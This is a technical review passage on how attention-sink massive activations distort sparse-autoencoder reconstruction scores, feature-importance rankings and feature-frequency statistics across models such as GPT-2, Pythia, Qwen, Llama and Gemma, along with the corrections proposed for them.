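The most thorough measurements of this kind of bias concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are used to break a model's activations into interpretable directions. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models and found that massive activations distort two common scores, the amount of activation variance an SAE explains and the damage caused by removing one of its features.

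### Training and scoring an SAE

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature activations z₁, …, z_m, none of them negative and most of them zero. The decoder has one direction d of length one for each feature, and rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small on average over many token positions.

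An SAE also needs a way to keep most features at zero. A TopK SAE, the type examined in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the k largest feature activations at each position and sets the others to zero. An older type, ReLU with an ℓ1 penalty, adds the sum of the feature activations to the training loss, so unlike TopK, it penalizes large activations.

The fraction of variance unexplained is

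FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the mean activation. Variance explained is 1 − FVU. To measure a feature's importance, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, set that feature to zero, and record how much the model's prediction loss rises.

Delisle and Tan used GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 5 million middle-layer activations on Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens, including those at the first token position. Their standard SAE is a TopK SAE with k = 64 and four times as many features as activation dimensions. They trained up to five of these SAEs per model, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

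### The dominance factor

Let w be the share of the variance that lies along PC1. The error along PC1 is perpendicular to the rest of the error, so their squared lengths add up and the FVU is a weighted average:

FVU = w · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) · FVU_content.

Content FVU is the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1. The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, and errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

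FVU_content ≈ FVU / (1 − w).

The dominance factor, 1/(1 − w), is the ratio of the content error to the reported error, where w is PC1's share of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance, but the unexplained 0.037%, multiplied by 890, is 33% of the variance outside PC1. The measured content FVU matches this. Across nine models, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%.

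| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The first column also gives the variance explained by an SAE that reconstructs PC1 perfectly and nothing else. In Qwen, such an SAE would explain 99.89% of the variance, so what the real SAE learned about the other directions adds only 0.07 percentage points.

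Total FVU can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Qwen's total FVU is 55 times lower than Pythia-70M's, but its content FVU is almost three times higher. Comparisons between layers or text lengths have the same problem, because both change w. In Pythia-160M, for example, the drop in PC1's share between 128-token and 2,049-token texts would lower the factor from 8 to 1.5.

Two SAEs trained on the same activations usually rank in the same order, because the factor is the same for both. The order can change if one reconstructs PC1 less accurately. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on whitened Qwen activations, which were rescaled to make the variance more equal across directions. Content error fell by 39%, but total error rose to 2.4 times the standard value. Judged only by variance explained, the whitened SAEs would look worse, even though they were better at almost everything except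 PC1.

A high total score still matters because the model's predictions depend on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced Qwen's PC1 component with its average, the prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4 nats. An unexplained 33% also compares well with PCA. Even the best 64 principal components outside PC1, chosen separately for each token, leave 47% of Qwen's content variance unexplained.

Content FVU also does not measure damage to the model. Pythia-6.9B had a lower content FVU (28%) than Qwen, but replacing activations with reconstructions raised its perplexity by 27%, compared with 12% for Qwen.

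### Important features that do not recur

SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported early on that training was robust to the random seed, but *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found large differences. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on identical data in identical order, with different starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE to a partner in the other, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

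By this rule, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were still easy to interpret. SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs did, which may help explain the earlier report.

Both SAEs were trained on the outputs of feed-forward blocks. Most of these blocks add little to massive activations, so sinks probably had little effect on these results.

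Delisle and Tan found that the most important features in GPT-2 recur across SAE training runs less often than the rest, even though the model and its data should constrain their directions more tightly. They counted a feature as recurring if any decoder direction in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Of all features, 46.6% recurred, but on average only 5.5% of the 50 most important did.

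The result was similar in Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, and milder in the two Llama models. Across models, the top features recurred less often when PC1 held more of the variance, with a correlation of −0.93. Layers within a single model showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held 93% of the variance at layer 12, where the top 50 features recurred at a rate of 8%. At the last layer, PC1 held 11% and the rate was 96%.

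Only the top of the ranking is affected. Of GPT-2's 150 most important features, 46% recurred, about the same share as in the whole dictionary. Of the top 300, 60% recurred. Across all features, importance and recurrence were weakly positively correlated (0.11 to 0.19).

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that seems at first to contradict this. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that removing random sets of features that recur in nearly every run did much more harm than removing four times as many features that recur in almost none. But their SAEs explained 89% of the variance, which is less than PC1 alone held in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 data, so either PC1 was much less dominant in Gerasimov and Rusalev's data or their SAEs reconstructed it poorly. Their result also describes typical features, for which Delisle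 and Tan found the same weak tendency.

### How features cancel

PC1 is a well-defined direction, but an SAE can rebuild it in many ways. Suppose an activation is 1,000 units long and points exactly along PC1. A single feature with the same direction can rebuild it. So can two features that point mostly elsewhere. Let v be the PC1 direction, let u be any direction perpendicular to it, and take

d₁ = 0.2v + 0.98u and d₂ = 0.2v − 0.98u.

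If both features have an activation of 2,500, each contributes 500 units along v. Their contributions along u are 2,450 and −2,450, which cancel. The reconstruction is perfect and uses two of the 64 active features the SAE is allowed.

The TopK loss is the same for every choice of u, so a second run can end up with a different one. If the two choices are perpendicular, features from the two runs have a cosine similarity of 0.2² = 0.04, and none of them count as recurring. Delisle and Tan prove that there are infinitely many such solutions with zero error.

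Setting one of the two features to zero breaks the cancellation:

| Features removed | Error along PC1 | Error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 500 | 2,450 |
| Both | 1,000 | 0 |

Removing one feature produces a total error of 2,500, compared with 1,000 for removing both. The importance score is computed by removing features one at a time, so it measures the larger error. Most of that error comes from the direction u, which was not part of the original activation.

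Delisle and Tan call features like these tiles. Their SAEs had 38 to 106 tiles per model, about 1% of the features in use. They measured each feature's alignment with PC1 by squared cosine similarity, which was 0.04 for the two features above. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the normal rate for the dictionary, while tiles, which have intermediate alignments, recurred at most 2.6% of the time. The few features with an alignment above 0.6 recurred in every run, but half the dictionaries had none.

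Several measurements support the cancellation account:

- For each of the top 50 features, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of its contribution outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, and 71% as much in Llama 3.1 8B.
- Outside PC1, the squared lengths of the individual contributions of Qwen's PC1-aligned features add up to 457 times the squared length of their sum. The ratio is close to 1 for random sets of features.
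- Removing 455 PC1-aligned features from GPT-2's SAE all at once raised the loss by 2.4 nats. Removing the top 50 features one at a time caused increases that add up to 4.8 nats.

An SAE can also represent a dominant direction more simply, with two features that point in opposite directions and together cover one line. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that features active at a large share of positions tend to come in such pairs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Feature activations can't be negative, so a quantity that is often nonzero and takes both signs needs one feature for each sign. Such pairs occur along PC1 in SAEs for Gemma 2, which may partly explain why the Gemma models show no inversion.

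### Penalizing large activations

In the example, the aligned feature needs an activation of 1,000, while the two tiles need a total of 5,000. A penalty on the sum of the activations should therefore discourage tiles. Delisle and Tan added this penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs. At a strength of 0.3, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the content FVU changed by less than 1%.

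However, SAEs trained with the penalty still divided PC1 among tiles instead of representing it with a single aligned feature. The number of features with intermediate alignment rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, and these features still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred, up from 3%. The penalty seems to have made different runs divide PC1 in the same way.

The penalty strength needs careful tuning. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training settings, the same nominal strength of 0.3 left almost no features active, and the autoencoder explained none of the content variance.

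SAEs trained with the older ℓ1 objective showed no inversion in any of the eight models compared, and their top-50 recurrence was 95–100%. The inversion appeared in TopK SAEs and two related types, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. But an ℓ1 penalty can reduce reconstruction accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues report that ℓ1 SAEs explained 83% of the variance with 62 active features, while TopK SAEs explained 89% with 64.

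Initializing one feature along PC1 raised top-50 recurrence in GPT-2 from 5.5% to 68% and cut the typical number of tiles from 65 to one, but it increased content FVU from 14.9% to 16.5%. Doubling the number of features barely changed the number of tiles.

### Bypassing PC1 or leaving its features out

In PC1 bypass, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction before passing it to the model. The model therefore still receives the signal that its sinks depend on.

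Their other correction works on an SAE that someone has already trained. It leaves every feature whose alignment with PC1 is at least 0.01 out of the importance ranking, which excludes 0.7–3.9% of the features and doesn't change the reconstructions. The table shows how often features recurred:

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 with bypass | Top 50 without PC1-aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
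| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |

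Excluding features that rarely recur is bound to raise the rate somewhat, but if importance and recurrence were unrelated, the rate would rise only to about that of the whole dictionary. It rises well above that in every model where the inversion had occurred, so the features that remain at the top recur unusually often.

They also affect the model's loss less than the original ranking suggested. In GPT-2, removing one of the original top 50 raised the loss by 0.097 nats on average. The average increase was about a seventh as large after the exclusion (0.013 nats) and with bypass (0.014 nats).

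Bypass also improved the reconstructions. Content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models, and inserting the SAE into Qwen added 44% less loss. At positions with very large norms, about 63 of the standard SAE's 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none to encode anything else. Even at ordinary positions, an average of 27 were aligned with PC1 in Qwen, compared with 3 in GPT-2, which may be why Qwen improved so much more.

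Masking can also fix the ranking without changing the SAE. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position of each text from the loss used to rank GPT-2's features, top-50 recurrence rose from 5.5% to 70%. This correction suits GPT-2 because its massive activations are mainly at the first position.

The effect is at least as large in crosscoders, which are SAE-like models that use one set of features to reconstruct two sets of activations, such as those from two layers or two training stages. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four such pairs from Pythia-1.4B and ranked features by how much each reduced the reconstruction error. Only 3–4% of the top 50 recurred, compared with 83–93% after bypassing PC1 in both sets. Bypass also lowered content FVU by 21–31%, compared with 1.6% in this model's SAEs. Bypassing a random direction instead left recurrence at 1–3%.

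### Steering with the corrected rankings

A feature that recurs isn't necessarily useful, so Delisle and Tan also tested whether the corrected rankings find features that control behaviour. They used sentences where the model must choose between "is" and "are", and picked five features from the top 50 of each ranking. They then set these features' activations to their values in a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preferred verb and the same edit based on a sentence with a different non-subject noun did not.

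| Model | Original top 50 | Without PC1-aligned features | With bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Random features also had a success rate of 0%, so the original ranking was no better than chance in the first four models. One would expect this if most of its top features were tiles. A sink's vector is nearly constant, so the tiles' activations would be almost the same in both sentences, and copying them would change almost nothing.

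The corrected rates are low partly because the edits were weak. When PC1-aligned features were excluded, doubling the size of the edit raised success to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen. With the original rankings, success stayed below 1%. Excluding PC1-aligned features helped less on another task, predicting which of two people receives something. It raised success from 0.4% to 12.3% in GPT-2 but by less than 3 percentage points in the other models.

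### What the corrections leave unchanged

Bypass hardly changes how often features recur between runs when the whole dictionary is counted. The rate was 47–66% in the standard SAEs and 44–68% with bypass, and only Qwen's rose by more than a few points, from 48% to 61%. Paulo and Belrose's main finding therefore still holds, because massive activations explain which features rank highest but not why so many features differ between runs.

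Bypass raised interpretability scores in two models and lowered them in two others. To compute the scores, Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each top feature and another use the description to predict where the feature is active. A score of 0.5 means the description did not help. With bypass, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.73 in GPT-2 and from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B, but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma 2 2B. When they swapped the two language models' roles, each score still moved in the same direction, but GPT-2's gain shrank to 0.05.

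Llama's drop may occur because its tiles are active almost only at BOS, which makes them easy to describe and predict. If so, its original features scored well on interpretability even though few of them would recur or carry any information about the text.

Delisle and Tan trained probing classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on 20 SAE features, and bypass changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. PC1 carries little information relevant to these tasks, since removing it from the full activations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

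Changing the encoder can make a much bigger difference. A standard encoder scores a feature by an inner product, which grows with the activation's norm. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, used a score closer to cosine similarity in SAEs for Qwen3-8B. Both kinds of SAE explained 77% of the variance, but the accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept rose from 67% to 81%. Most features in the standard SAE had no counterpart in the new one, and 86% of those features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. Sinks make up far less than a quarter of tokens, so ordinary differences in norm also affect what an SAE learns, and removing PC1 doesn't correct for them.

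Delisle and Tan's SAEs are also small and briefly trained. Delisle and Tan drew about 82 million training examples from a pool of 5 million activations, whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of features that almost never recur falls with more training but levels off at about 8%. No one appears to have tested whether the inversion holds in SAEs trained at Paulo and Belrose's scale. Delisle and Tan measured content FVU in released SAEs, but not the recurrence of those SAEs' top features.

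### Which importance rankings are exposed

A feature ranking is most at risk when it comes from a TopK-type SAE on a layer dominated by PC1, the text used for ranking includes the sinks, and researchers use only the top hundred or so features. Delisle and Tan mention two earlier studies that used feature rankings. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) traced circuits of features, and Marks and colleagues (2025) searched for features that lead classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues. Cunningham and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty, the type that showed no inversion, so their rankings are probably safer. No one seems to have published a rerun of either study that excludes PC1-aligned features.

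Most other ways of measuring importance have the same problem. In GPT-2, 4% of the top 50 features recurred when Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's activation with its mean instead of zero, and 7–13% recurred when they estimated importance from gradients. Gradient-based rankings were also unreliable in the Gemma models, where 16–46% of the top 50 recurred, compared with 58% of the whole dictionary. The Gemma models therefore show no inversion when importance is measured by removing features, but they do when it is estimated from gradients.

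Delisle and Tan got much better results in some models by leaving a feature's zeros alone and replacing each nonzero activation with another nonzero value of the same feature. Top-50 recurrence was then 83% in GPT-2 and 97% in Llama 3.1 8B without any other correction, but only 28% in Pythia-1.4B. This is probably because a tile's activation is nearly constant when the sink is nearly constant, so swapping one value for another preserves the cancellation. Where massive activations vary more in size, the swap would still disturb the cancellation.

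## Token filters, scaling and feature frequency in sparse autoencoders

Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs on every position, including sinks. Most researchers download public SAEs, whose makers usually drop or rescale the largest activations before training. This keeps massive activations from distorting some scores, but it also changes which features count as dead or overactive, and it can leave an SAE unable to reconstruct the activation at a sink.

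### What public SAEs leave out and rescale

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They left out activations at BOS, at the end-of-sequence token (EOS) and at padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. They then multiplied the remaining vectors by one constant so that their mean squared norm was one. This let them reuse the same training settings across layers, whose raw norms can differ by orders of magnitude. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they also left out the template tokens that open the user's turn, because these have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

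In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extend the collection to the Gemma 3 models and again use a single constant. They describe only what changed from the first release and mention no change to the token filter, so it is presumably the same.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which trains sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, puts BOS at the start of every text but leaves BOS and EOS activations out of training. It scales the activations by a constant that sets their mean norm, rather than their mean squared norm, to a fixed value.

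OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalize each token's activation vector separately. According to Delisle and Tan, the SAEs subtract the mean of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate and then scale the vector to length one.

The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models and filters by norm instead of by token, excluding activations with extremely large norms, but it gives no cutoff. These outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. A filter for special tokens would have missed them, because Qwen3 texts don't start with BOS and the first token is usually an ordinary word.

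| Step | SAEs | Sink at BOS | Sink at an ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop special tokens | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope | removes it | no effect |
| Drop extreme norms | Qwen-Scope | removes it | removes it if it exceeds the cutoff |
| Normalize each token | OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | limits it to one vote in T | limits it to one vote in T |
| Multiply everything by one constant | Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope | no effect | no effect |

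The scaling in the last row changes neither PC1's share of the variance nor the FVU, because a common constant multiplies the error and the variance by the same factor.

### When the scaling constant is itself an average

A single constant can still cause trouble during training, because it comes from an average over positions. Take the earlier example, with ordinary vectors of length 10 and one sink of length 1,000 per text. If the constant sets the average to one, ordinary vectors end up with these lengths:

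| Positions in the average | Mean squared norm set to one | Mean norm set to one |
|---|---|---|
| All, 128-token texts | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| All, 1,024-token texts | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| All except the sink | 1 | 1 |

The Gemma Scope SAEs minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features),

where λ sets the price of each active feature. Shrinking ordinary vectors to 0.11 makes their squared errors about 79 times smaller, so each active feature costs 79 times as much relative to the error it removes. The SAE would then use far fewer features on ordinary tokens. With 1,024-token texts, the factor is about 11.

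A smaller λ would compensate in any one layer. But massive activations appear in only some layers, so the right λ would differ between layers, and the scaling constant is meant to prevent such differences. Lieberum and colleagues avoid the problem at BOS because they never collect its activations. Llama Scope is less exposed in any case, because it uses the mean norm and its TopK SAEs fix the number of active features directly.

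### Total and content error in released SAEs

Delisle and Tan measured total and content FVU for about 50 released SAEs on Wikipedia text. If the ratio of content to total FVU is near one, PC1 hardly affects the reported score.

| SAEs | Median ratio of content FVU to total FVU |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope, extreme norms removed (early and middle layers) | about 1.03 |
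| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |

The ratio depends on both the SAE and how it is scored. For the same GPT-2 SAE, the ratio is 10.9 when error is measured on the original activations and 1.03 when it is measured on the normalized ones. The Pythia figure is for 2,049-token texts. That SAE's total FVU is 11.9% on those texts and 2.4% on 128-token texts, so it looks five times better on the short texts, although its content FVU is slightly worse there (19.4%, against 17.8% on the long ones).

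The median ratio for Gemma Scope is low, but there is some variation between layers. Even with special tokens excluded, the ratio is 1.25 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 1.56 in layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. Dropping BOS therefore doesn't fully equalize the variance in the middle layers, though the remaining imbalance is small compared with Qwen's.

Filters also make scores from different sources hard to compare. A Llama Scope SAE for layer 16 has a total FVU of 37%, while the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on the same layer, with BOS included, have a total FVU of 0.83%. The Llama Scope SAE is therefore 45 times worse by total FVU, but only 1.5 times worse by content FVU (38% against 25.5%). Even the smaller gap is partly expected, because the Llama Scope SAE uses half as many active features and the other SAEs were trained on the kind of text used in the test.

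Definitions of variance explained differ too. He et al. divide the squared error by the squared length of the activations, without subtracting the mean. Suppose the mean's norm is 40% of a typical activation's, which is within the range Tuomi found in Phi-2. The mean then accounts for 16% of the squared length, so an SAE that leaves 30% of the variance unexplained would have an unexplained fraction of only 25% by this definition.

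### SAEs at positions they never saw

The ratio of 99 for Qwen-Scope is easy to misread. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained themselves, a high ratio meant that accurate reconstruction of PC1 hid errors elsewhere. Qwen-Scope SAEs never trained on the extreme activations, so much of the error comes from failing on those. These are the results for two SAEs with 50 active features:

| | Total FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, filtered | Content FVU, filtered |
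|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 102% | 17,843% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| Layer 18 | 22.5% | 2,077% | 32.9% | 33.7% |

In layer 7, the SAE does worse on the full set of tokens than replacing every activation with the mean. Its reconstructions are reasonable once the filter removes 0.8% of the activations. In layer 18, including the tokens the SAE handles badly lowers the total FVU, because they add more variance than error.

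Since the Qwen team's cutoff is unknown, Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. In layers 7 and 18, all three gave the same results because the sinks' norms are far above even the highest cutoff. In layer 30, the two lower cutoffs removed 0.8% of activations, but the highest removed essentially none and left the ratio at about 4. An unstated cutoff may therefore matter in late layers.

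A more direct test of filtering is to train two SAEs that differ only in whether their training data includes extreme activations. Delisle and Tan did this for four models, filtering one SAE's data to remove activations whose norm after mean subtraction was more than ten times the median. They measured content FVU (the fraction of variance unexplained on tokens below that cutoff) and the model's prediction loss, in nats, when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations.

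| Model | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, filtered training | Loss, standard | Loss, filtered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6% | 13.4% | 4.11 | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.9% | 22.8% | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 3.04 | 3.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.8% | 34.3% | 2.50 | 2.87 |

Filtering barely improved results on ordinary tokens, and in Qwen it made those results worse. It also made the model's predictions much worse when the SAE was inserted, more than tripling GPT-2's perplexity. This is probably because the SAE replaces each sink's activation with a poor reconstruction, so later heads lose the constant vector they rely on. PC1 bypass, which returns the dominant component to the model unchanged, did not cause this damage.

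Keeping the sinks in training and normalizing each token is less disruptive. When each token's norm was saved and restored afterwards, the loss was 4.13 in GPT-2 and 3.19 in Pythia-1.4B, close to the losses with standard SAEs. In Qwen, however, a version that also subtracts each vector's mean coordinate raised content FVU (fraction of variance unexplained) from 32% to 47%, measured on all tokens.

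Qwen's poor results with both methods may have the same cause. Delisle and Tan first subtract a mean that includes the sinks, which shifts every ordinary vector in the same direction. In a model with sinks as extreme as Qwen's, this shift could be much longer than the vectors, and the SAE would have to use capacity to reconstruct it.

An SAE trained on filtered tokens can still be safe to insert if the researcher keeps the model's own activations at the token positions excluded from training. Leaving special tokens out of the average loss is not enough, because if the SAE overwrites BOS, predictions get worse at all the later tokens, which the average still includes.

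Some special tokens are also worth keeping because researchers want to study or steer the model there. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, for example, comes from a template token after the user's request. Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat SAEs on the template tokens after the request and excluded only those before it. An SAE trained without any template tokens would have no features fitted to the position that the refusal direction comes from.

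### How text length changes feature frequency

A feature that is active only at BOS has a frequency of 1/T in T-token texts if the count includes BOS, and zero if it doesn't. With BOS included, its frequency is 0.78% in 128-token texts and 0.098% in 1,024-token texts. The feature is equally useful to the SAE in each case, but its frequency may be above a cutoff in one case and below it in another.

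Researchers call a feature dead if it is almost never active. For example, He and colleagues test features on 100,000 tokens and consider it satisfactory if about 10% are never active in that sample. If the sample consists of 1,024-token texts, a feature active only on BOS would be active 98 times with BOS included, but would count as dead with BOS masked. This shouldn't happen often in SAEs trained without BOS, but it can if someone trains an SAE with BOS and then masks it when counting.

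The effect on the overall share of dead features would be small. Delisle and Tan found that 62 features in their Llama 3.1 8B SAE, or 0.4% of the dictionary, reconstruct PC1 and are active almost only at BOS. But those 62 are enough to fill the top 50 of an importance ranking. They rank only features active at more than about 0.094% of positions, so BOS-only features would have dropped out if the texts had averaged more than 1,065 tokens. A frequency cutoff can therefore remove the inversion by accident.

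At the other extreme, a feature is commonly called dense if its frequency is above 10%. A feature active only on BOS exceeds this cutoff only if the texts have fewer than ten tokens. A feature active only on the ten tokens of a chat template has a frequency of 10% in a 100-token conversation and 1% in a 1,000-token one. A feature active only on the first 100 positions has a frequency of 78% in 128-token texts and just under 10% in 1,024-token texts.

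Sinks can also distort the average number of active features, the usual measure of how sparse an SAE is. TopK SAEs avoid this problem because they limit that number at every position. A JumpReLU SAE keeps every feature whose activation exceeds a learned threshold. Suppose it has 16,384 features, with 50 active at an ordinary position, and each text contains one sink whose vector is 100 times longer than the others. Almost any feature that points even slightly in the sink's direction could then pass its threshold. If the features pointed in random directions, about half of them would be active at the sink. The average would then be 114 in 128-token texts and 58 in 1,024-token texts, although ordinary positions would still have 50.

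Llama Scope (He et al.) could have had this problem. It trains TopK SAEs, then converts them to JumpReLU with a threshold that keeps the average number of active features at the original k. If that average included a BOS position like the one in the example, a target of 50 in 1,024-token texts would leave an average of only about 42 features active at ordinary positions.

### Dense features

Lieberum and colleagues masked special tokens when counting how often Gemma Scope's features were active, and still found a cluster of features active at a large share of positions. One sink per text can't account for these, so either the training process creates them or the model has signals that are present almost everywhere.

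*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested this in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers removed the space spanned by an SAE's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE learned dense features again. Training for longer also did not reduce the number of dense features. This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the model. However, layer 25 is the last layer, and its dense features differ from those in the middle of the network, where massive activations are usually most prominent.

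The first principal component (PC1) explains only a small part of the dense features. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, one opposed pair of dense features had a cosine similarity with PC1 above 0.75, but no others lay mostly along PC1 or even within the top five components. The pair remained when the number of features or the sparsity changed, and not many more like it appeared.

Some of the other dense features track position. To find them, the researchers projected activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto each feature's direction and compared these projections with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. They classed a feature as tracking position if the absolute rank correlation exceeded 0.4. Features that track position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and features that track position in the whole text appeared throughout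 the model. Because these signals change through a text, the frequency of such features can depend on text length even when BOS is masked.

In layer 25, about 40% of the dense features were partly aligned with directions that have little direct effect on the predicted word. At least one pair of these features regulates the model's confidence in its predictions. Another 20% of the dense features promote or suppress words that start with a particular letter. The researchers suggest that some of the partly aligned features may carry an attention-sink signal, but they didn't test this. Across all layers, they could explain fewer than half of the dense features.

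Sinks could still create dense features indirectly in an SAE that trains on them, because subtracting a mean that includes sinks shifts all the ordinary vectors. The SAE's fixed offset could absorb this shift, but so could a feature that is active at nearly every token. No one seems to have checked how often the shift produces such a feature.

McDougall and colleagues instead penalized frequent features during training. A strong enough penalty eliminated every feature with a frequency above 10%. They also found that frequent features were slightly less interpretable, which is one reason to penalize them. But if frequent features represent real signals, the penalty can't remove those signals from the activations. The SAE has to divide them among rarer features or leave them unexplained, and a histogram of feature frequencies wouldn't show which happened.

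### Short contexts after BOS

BOS can influence an SAE even when its own activation is left out, because the positions just after it have little other context. At the second position, the model has seen only BOS and one token, so the activation is identical whenever that token follows BOS. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, argue that this skews the training data. Common short sequences recur, some of them over a million times more often than an arbitrary sequence of the same length, while long contexts almost never repeat. An SAE can lower its average error by memorizing the common short sequences.

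To test this, they fed GPT-2 single tokens, each preceded by BOS, and examined a widely used public SAE. The SAE rebuilt common tokens more accurately than rare ones and used fewer features. In layer 8, single tokens activated 76% of the features. They estimate that 35–45% of the SAE's features mainly rebuild common single tokens and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs.

Lieberum and colleagues found a related pattern in Gemma 2 9B. With special tokens masked, SAE reconstruction error was close to zero at the first few positions, then rose rapidly. For the residual stream, it kept rising before levelling off. An average over short texts therefore makes these SAEs look more accurate than an average over long ones. Either memorized openings or simpler activations at positions where the model has little context would produce this pattern.

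The remedy Dooms and Wilhelm propose is a lookup table with one learned vector per vocabulary token. The reconstruction becomes

x̂ = b + w_t + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where w_t is the table's vector for the current token t. The features then need to rebuild only what the context adds. They initialize w_t, up to a scale factor, with the activation the model produces for t right after BOS. In many models, using t alone would produce a sink's vector instead.

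With the table, SAEs for GPT-2 matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features, and they reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token. In Pythia-1.4B, inserting the SAE at layer 12 raised the model's loss by 4.5% with the table and 7.6% without it, though these SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm also judged the features more complex in a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, but that sample is too small to be strong evidence.

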